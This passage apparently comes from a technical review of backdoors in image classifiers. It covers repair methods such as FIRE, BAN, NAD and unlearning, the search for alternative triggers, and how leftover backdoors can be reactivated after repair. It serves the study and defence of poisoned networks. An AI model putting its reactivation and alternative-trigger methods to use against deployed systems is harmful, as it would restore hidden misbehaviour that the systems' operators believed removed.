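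In practice, a defender wouldn't have the trigger, so FIRE needs 100 clean images and a separate detector that flags triggered images. It estimates the direction by averaging two differences, one between flagged and clean images and the other between flagged images and blurred, recoloured copies of themselves. It updates this estimate with every flagged image, then tries one depth after another until the prediction changes, and returns the new prediction.

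On the CIFAR-10 network in the table, this raised accuracy on triggered images from 23% for the first flagged BadNets image to 86% for the tenth. For the blended pattern, accuracy reached 64% at the tenth image, compared with 93% from paired images at the best depth. But for three of the seven attacks on traffic signs, accuracy was lower at the tenth image than at the first. By the tenth image, FIRE beat an existing repair method based on image generation in all 21 combinations. It took about 11 to 27 milliseconds per image, compared with about 1.4 seconds or more for the other method.

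### Do neurons and directions conflict?

The two accounts are related, because pruning a neuron is a special case of removing a direction. If the direction r̂ has a value of 1 for one neuron and 0 for all the others, the formula W − r̂r̂ᵀW sets that neuron's weights to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

The accounts differ on how many neurons share the shift. In the hypothetical layer of 400 neurons, pruning 20 well-chosen ones would remove all of the shift if the trigger affected a single neuron, but only 5% of its squared length if the trigger affected all 400 equally. A researcher could measure the share removed in a real network by summing the squares of the direction's values for the pruned neurons and dividing by the same sum for all neurons in the layer. Both methods succeed against BadNets and blended triggers, but that doesn't settle how concentrated the backdoors were without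 such a comparison on the same network.

Some backdoors are probably concentrated in fewer neurons than others. Wu and Wang stopped most of their backdoors by removing about 5% of neurons, and in the experiments with Neural Cleanse, 1% of the neurons in one layer were enough to keep a backdoor working. Karayalçin and colleagues argue that there is less reason to expect neurons dedicated to a backdoor in transformers, because transformer features needn't correspond to individual neurons.

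Neither account places the backdoor in a single part of the network. A trigger's signal has to pass from the pixels to the prediction, and blocking it at any point along the way can stop the backdoor. Two researchers could therefore each stop the backdoor by removing parts of different layers, and both would have found something it needed. For a patch, the signal seems to start in detectors tied to a position and end as the same evidence for the target class that ordinary images of that class produce.

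### What would half a trigger do inside the network?

The backdoor direction offers a way to measure a partial trigger that doesn't depend on the final prediction. If x is a clean image and x″ is the same image with a partial trigger, the share of the usual shift that remains is

share = (h(x″) − h(x)) · r / ‖r‖²

This value is 0 without a trigger and averages 1 with the full trigger across the images used to define r. Plotting it against how much of the trigger is visible would show whether the internal signal grows steadily or jumps.

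The first layer's response should change gradually with the number of visible trigger pixels, because a filter adds up contributions from separate pixels. Later steps in the network can be more abrupt. Suppose each of nine trigger pixels contributes 2 to a hypothetical neuron, which has a bias of −10 and outputs zero whenever the total is negative. With all nine pixels visible, its activation is 8. With six visible it is 2, so losing a third of the trigger removes three quarters of the activation. With five or fewer it is 0. If many neurons have different thresholds, their combined shift in activation could still grow smoothly.

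Averaging over images could also hide jumps, as it does for success rates, so such a study would have to report both the mean and the spread across images for several layers.

The pruning and direction experiments above all used complete triggers, so they don't show whether the backdoor signal grows steadily or jumps as the trigger becomes more complete. In the closest measurements, Lin and colleagues found that more opaque triggers moved the activations of backdoor neurons further from their clean values. This makes an all-or-nothing signal less likely for faded triggers, but covering part of a trigger could have a different effect.

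How the signal grows would matter for a defence like FIRE, which normally subtracts the whole direction. If half a trigger produced 40% of the usual shift, FIRE would subtract two and a half times as much as it should and could push the image towards another wrong class. Estimating the direction from flagged images that contain partial triggers might reduce the problem, but only if those triggers all produced shifts of about the same size.

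The measurement would also distinguish between two reasons a partial trigger can leave the prediction unchanged. The network may not have detected the fragment, or it may have detected it while the evidence for the true class remained stronger. A share near zero would point to the first explanation, and a share of 50% to the second. In the second case, the same fragment could still activate the backdoor on an image that is harder for the network to classify.

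## Do other patterns activate the same backdoor, and does removing the known trigger remove it?

A backdoor usually responds to many patterns besides the planted trigger, and part of the backdoor can remain after a repair stops that trigger from working. Measuring how much remains is hard because even a clean network can be made to choose a particular wrong class by slight pixel changes found through a search. Researchers call images altered this way adversarial examples. A pattern counts as an alternative trigger only if it works because of the backdoor, and a high success rate alone doesn't show that.

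### A continuous set of 3×3 patterns

Neural Cleanse returns one pattern per class, but a second search from a different random start can return a different one. In *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, Qiao, Yang and Li (2019) planted a 3×3 trigger in a CIFAR-10 network and searched for it repeatedly. The recovered patterns formed a continuous set, and many worked better than the planted trigger.

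To map such sets, they trained small networks, called generators, to turn random numbers into 3×3 patterns. A generator tries to minimise

max(0, τ − F) − α · variety

where F is the backdoored network's average probability for the target class and τ is a threshold such as 0.8. Once the patterns pass the threshold, the first term is zero. The generator then gains nothing by making them stronger, only by making them more varied.

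Qiao and colleagues tested 51 black-and-white triggers. Nine pixels allow 2⁹ = 512 patterns, and 51 remain if rotations, reflections and colour inversions count as the same pattern. The patterns generated for the target class always had an average success rate above 94.3%, while those generated by the same search for every other class stayed below 5.8%. This is good evidence that the patterns work through the backdoor, because nine-pixel patterns rarely worked for classes without one.

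One network that had learned a checkerboard trigger also responded to the checkerboard with black and white swapped, and to some patterns in between. All the generated patterns were 3×3, because the method assumes that the defender knows the trigger's size. The experiment shows that the colours needn't match the planted trigger, but not how few pixels are enough.

The variety of working patterns also matters for repair. Qiao and colleagues retrained each network on images that carried generated patterns and correct labels, which lowered the planted trigger's success rate from 92.3–99.8% to 1.2–5.9%. Retraining with a single recovered pattern left the success rate at 2.4–51.4%, so one pattern can be a poor substitute for the real trigger. They tested only the planted trigger after retraining, so the other patterns may still have worked.

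### Alternatives built without the trigger

*Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (Sun, Agarwal and Kolter, 2020) describes a way to make alternative triggers for backdoors planted with larger patches, without the original trigger or the training data. The researchers altered test images until a noise-resistant version of the network misclassified them, then turned noticeable blotches of colour in those images into 30×30 patches. On a five-class ImageNet network with a BadNets backdoor, their best patch worked on 89.2% of images, while the planted trigger worked on 72.6%. Patches cropped at random from the altered images worked on only 11.0%.

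They also tried a black-and-white trigger on a network that distinguished pandas from aeroplanes. The trigger's colours were little help in identifying it, since pandas are also black and white. Two alternative triggers that looked like noise still worked on 88.6% and 83.0% of images, compared with 75.8% for the original trigger.

Five people with a basic knowledge of machine learning used the method on poisoned and clean networks from the TrojAI programme. Their patches had a success rate of 97% on the poisoned networks and 6% on the clean ones. Many studies of this kind don't include clean networks.

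The 6% shows only that this method rarely finds such patterns in clean networks, not that they have none. A natural backdoor can be nearly as reliable as a planted one. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used an optimiser to find a patch that covered 0.9% of the image and made a normally trained VGG16 network assign 93.82% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images to one class.

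### How far must the features move?

In the most direct recent study of alternative triggers, *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue that poisoning creates a region in the network's internal features that many different patterns can reach. They tested ResNet-18 and VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, with four kinds of backdoor.

One test used 100 clean CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor. Each image's features in the layer just before the final classification were moved along the backdoor direction, which is the average shift that the trigger causes. A displacement of 1 is as far as the trigger moves that image's features. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% at 0 to about 90% at 0.6 and nearly 100% at 1. This probability varied most between images at displacements from 0.3 to 0.7.

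The backdoor in this network evidently activates without the full internal shift. A partial trigger that produced 60% of the shift in the same direction would probably activate it on most images. The test doesn't show how many of the trigger's pixels would produce that 60%, because nobody removed any pixels.

The smooth curve is also weaker evidence for a special backdoor mechanism than it looks. The final layer is linear, so moving steadily in any fixed direction changes each class's score at a steady rate. With only two classes, the probability of the target class at displacement a would be

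p = 1 / (1 + e^(M − v·a))

where M is how far the target class starts behind and v is how fast it catches up. A curve that passes through 7% at 0 and 90% at 0.6 has M ≈ 2.6 and v ≈ 8.0, and it reaches 99.5% at 1, much as the measured average did. Moving from the features of a deer towards those of an ordinary target-class image would give the same kind of curve. The experiment shows that the direction is enough to change the prediction, but not that it differs from ordinary evidence for the target class.

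### Alternative triggers or adversarial examples?

Abad and colleagues then searched for pixel changes with the same effect. Starting from a clean image, they adjusted all of its pixels within a small limit, both to raise the probability of the target class and to push the features along the backdoor direction. Computing that direction requires the original trigger, so the method can only be used to study a backdoor that is already known.

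Abad and colleagues ran an ordinary targeted adversarial search, which has only the first aim, as a baseline. Each pair in the table gives the success rate on ResNet-18 of the ordinary search, then of the guided one. Both searches could change each colour value by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Images | BadNets patch | Blended picture | WaNet warping | Different trigger for each image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
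| CIFAR-10 | 99.9% / 99.8% | 99.7% / 99.5% | 100% / 100% | 93.6% / 92.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 98.4% / 96.3% | 95.5% / 94.2% | 99.2% / 98.7% | 82.1% / 80.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 93.2% / 89.5% | 98.1% / 97.5% | 96.4% / 96.3% | 68.8% / 63.4% |

Guidance didn't raise the success rate in any of the twelve cases. On the CIFAR-10 network with the BadNets patch, the ordinary search reached 99.89% without any information about the backdoor. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that a network can mistake a cat for a dog because of the backdoor or because the altered cat has acquired ordinary dog features.

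The obvious control is to run the same search on an unpoisoned network. Abad and colleagues trained clean networks and found that the planted triggers had no effect on them, but they don't report searching a clean network at any limit, in either the main text or the appendices.

A clean CIFAR-10 network would probably fail this test badly. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) searched for a single faint pattern to add to every triggered image, with a limit of about 13 on the same scale. The pattern reached 85.0% on clean CIFAR-10 networks. A search that can make a different pattern for each image, with more than twice that limit, should do better.

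Abad and colleagues' formal definition of the backdoor region adds to the difficulty because it includes all features that the final layer assigns to the target class. An ordinary photograph from that class therefore lies inside the region. They argue that alternative triggers must exist because the network compresses many pixel values into fewer features, so many different changes to an image can cause the same internal shift. This argument is plausible, but it applies equally to clean networks.

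They also searched for small pixel changes that would cause any error. The target class was among the least common wrong answers, and on the WaNet network only 1.03% of images ended up there. But when Wu and Wang disturbed neurons instead of pixels, most errors landed in the target class. A defender therefore can't rule out a backdoor just because small pixel changes rarely move images into a suspected target class.

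### What alignment can show

The evidence for the guided search is alignment, which measures how strongly an altered image's features point in the backdoor direction. The guided search achieved higher alignment than the ordinary one in all settings, and the gap was widest when the search gave alignment the most weight. Unlike success rates, this result shows that the new patterns and the planted trigger affect the features in a similar way.

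But the search rewards alignment, which partly explains why the alignment is high. The direction also contains ordinary evidence for the target class, as Karayalçin and colleagues showed by editing weights in vision transformers. In the layer just before the output, almost any change that raises the target class's score tends to point in the same direction.

Abad and colleagues report that the ordinary search reached fairly similar alignment, and they take this to mean that both searches find the backdoor. The similarity could equally mean that the direction mostly represents ordinary evidence for the target class.

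For a patch, alignment with the backdoor direction would be more informative in an earlier layer. In the transformers with a BadNets patch, faint changes that led to the target class were almost unrelated to that direction halfway through the network. Removing the direction from the weights would be an even better test. If the alternative triggers then stopped working while equally faint changes could still reach other classes, that would be strong evidence that the alternatives relied on the backdoor.

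The alternatives found by Abad and colleagues also differ from a patch because the search makes each one for a single image and a single network. Nobody could print one on a sticker and expect it to work on other pictures. Qiao and colleagues found patterns that work across many images, as did Sun and colleagues. Abad and colleagues leave reusable alternatives to future work, and say that these would be the strongest evidence for their account. That evidence would still need a comparison with a clean network, because Tao and colleagues found a reusable patch in a normal network too.

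### After the planted trigger stops working

Abad and colleagues repeated their search on CIFAR-10 networks after two repairs, BAN and NAD. BAN retrains a network while disturbing its neurons in ways that tend to expose a backdoor. NAD retrains a network to focus on the same parts of an image as a clean teacher network.

| Backdoor | After BAN: planted trigger | After BAN: alternatives | After NAD: planted trigger | After NAD: alternatives |
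|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Blended picture | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| WaNet warping | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Different trigger for each image | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

Chance is about 10% here, so most of the planted triggers had stopped working. Abad and colleagues' figures don't establish their conclusion that the backdoor survived, because a clean network might score just as high. They could easily have made this comparison, since they had already trained a clean teacher for NAD. The size of the pixel changes is also unclear, because the main experiments allow changes of up to 32 but the appendix gives 8 as the default.

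They also tried unlearning, in which a defender retrains the network on triggered images with correct labels. Unlearning the planted trigger reduced its success rate to about chance, except for the backdoor that used a different trigger for each image. Alternative triggers made before unlearning often still worked, and new searches afterward also found working triggers.

Unlearning the alternatives was even less effective. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the alternatives still worked on 95.7% to 99.3% of images afterwards for the patch, blended and WaNet backdoors. For the remaining backdoor, the rate fell to 17.8%, but a new search with the larger limit raised it to 73.8%.

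Abad and colleagues say this happens because the search explores a broad backdoor region, and suppressing one route leaves others open. But adversarial examples would probably behave the same way. Each one exploits the details of a particular image, so training the model to classify some of them correctly may not protect it from the rest.

### Do repaired networks differ from clean ones?

Other experiments did compare the two, and they suggest that repairs often leave something behind. Zhu and colleagues added their shared faint pattern to triggered images on clean networks and on networks that had gone through six different repairs:

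| Network and images | Clean | Repaired | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 93.9% | 8.9 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.8% | 71.0% | 31.3 |
| ResNet-18, German traffic signs | 53.3% | 67.1% | 13.8 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.8% | 85.2% | 16.4 |

On CIFAR-10, the modest difference for ResNet-18 is slightly overstated because the average includes repairs that hadn't worked. Neural Cleanse, for example, left four of the seven backdoors untouched. Four repairs had cut the planted trigger's success rate to below 7% on average. After those repairs, the shared pattern's success rate was 92.2%, about 7 points higher than on clean networks. After one of them, i-BAU, it was 84.8%, so the network was no easier to fool than a clean one.

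Zhu and colleagues also compared activations in the channels most affected by the trigger, scaling the result so that the backdoored network scored 1 and a clean network scored 0. Repaired networks often scored high even when the planted trigger almost never worked, and in most cases the higher-scoring ones were easier to reactivate. This fits the earlier distinction between detecting a trigger and acting on it, since a repair can stop the network from acting on the trigger while leaving much of the detection intact.

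A later paper, *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025), tested its repair against reactivation on German traffic signs, and the attack's success rate stayed below 50% in half of the cases. The repair may have worked better than this suggests, because Zhu and colleagues reached 50.9% on clean traffic-sign networks in a similar test where the search could only query the network.

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested whether repaired networks relearn the backdoor by retraining them for five epochs on 1,000 images. The number of triggered images among them was less than 1% of the number used to plant the backdoor, which is fewer than 25 for CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training data poisoned.

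Repaired networks quickly recovered the backdoor from a few examples. After Wu and Wang's pruning method, which had looked very effective when tested with only the planted trigger, the backdoor's success rate returned to about 82% on average. Clean networks didn't learn the backdoor from so few examples, so the recovery can't be explained by any network learning it this easily.

When Min and colleagues retrained a backdoored network on images with the real trigger and correct labels, the backdoor did not return. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning, the attack's average success rate was 1.3% after this repair and 2.2% after they tried to restore the backdoor. A repair that used recovered triggers instead of the real one was less robust.

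This seems to contradict Abad and colleagues, who found that alternative triggers still worked after the network unlearned the real one. However, Min and colleagues tested whether the network could easily relearn the planted trigger, while Abad and colleagues tested whether a search could still find patterns that produce the target class. The results can both be right if many of the alternatives are largely adversarial examples. This explanation is likely but not proven, because the unlearning procedures also differed.

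Min and colleagues also found a way to distinguish the two kinds of pattern. The faint changes they first found for reactivating repaired networks also fooled clean networks, so they penalised changes that fooled a network repaired with the real trigger. The resulting changes raised the success rate on triggered images by 66 percentage points on average, but had little effect on images without the trigger or on clean networks. Some of this selectivity was likely given the penalty, but a pattern that needs both the trigger and a formerly backdoored network is much better evidence of a leftover backdoor than one that only makes a network predict the target class.

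### Which triggers should a test of a repair include?

Testing only the planted trigger at its training strength can miss a backdoor that a repair has weakened but not removed. Suppose a trigger at an opacity of 0.3 adds 12 to the target class's score, and an image needs an increase of 6 to switch to that class. A repair that cuts the 12 to 5 makes this trigger fail. But if the increase is proportional to opacity, the same trigger at full opacity would add about 17 and still work. Tests should therefore include triggers both stronger and fainter than the one used in training.

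Partial triggers are usually weaker than the full trigger, but after unlearning they might still work when the full trigger fails. A network retrained on complete nine-pixel triggers with correct labels might learn that all nine pixels together are harmless, yet still respond to six of them. The face recognisers that learned to ignore ordinary glasses show that correctly labelled examples can have such narrow effects. None of these repair studies tested for this. A good test would cover different parts of the trigger at several levels of completeness, including each separate piece if the attacker might have trained with pieces.

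Reusable alternative patterns should come from several independent searches, and the defender should keep some of them out of the repair. Otherwise the network may pass the test only because it has memorised the patterns it was retrained on. The checkerboard result is also a reason to include patterns with inverted colours.

The tester should apply all of these patterns to the backdoored network, the repaired network and a clean network of the same design, and report each network's trigger-free rate. If a search produces the patterns, the tester has to rerun it on each network with the same limit on pixel changes and the same number of steps. Reusing patterns made for the backdoored network would make the clean one look safer than it is. Running the search for other target classes would also help, as it did for Qiao and colleagues, because a leftover backdoor should make one class easier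 to reach than the rest.

After a repair, brief retraining on a few triggered images can reveal a backdoor that no pattern activates any more. This retraining requires access to the weights, so it doesn't represent what someone could do with an image alone. It matters most to a developer who plans to train the repaired network further on data that might still contain the trigger.
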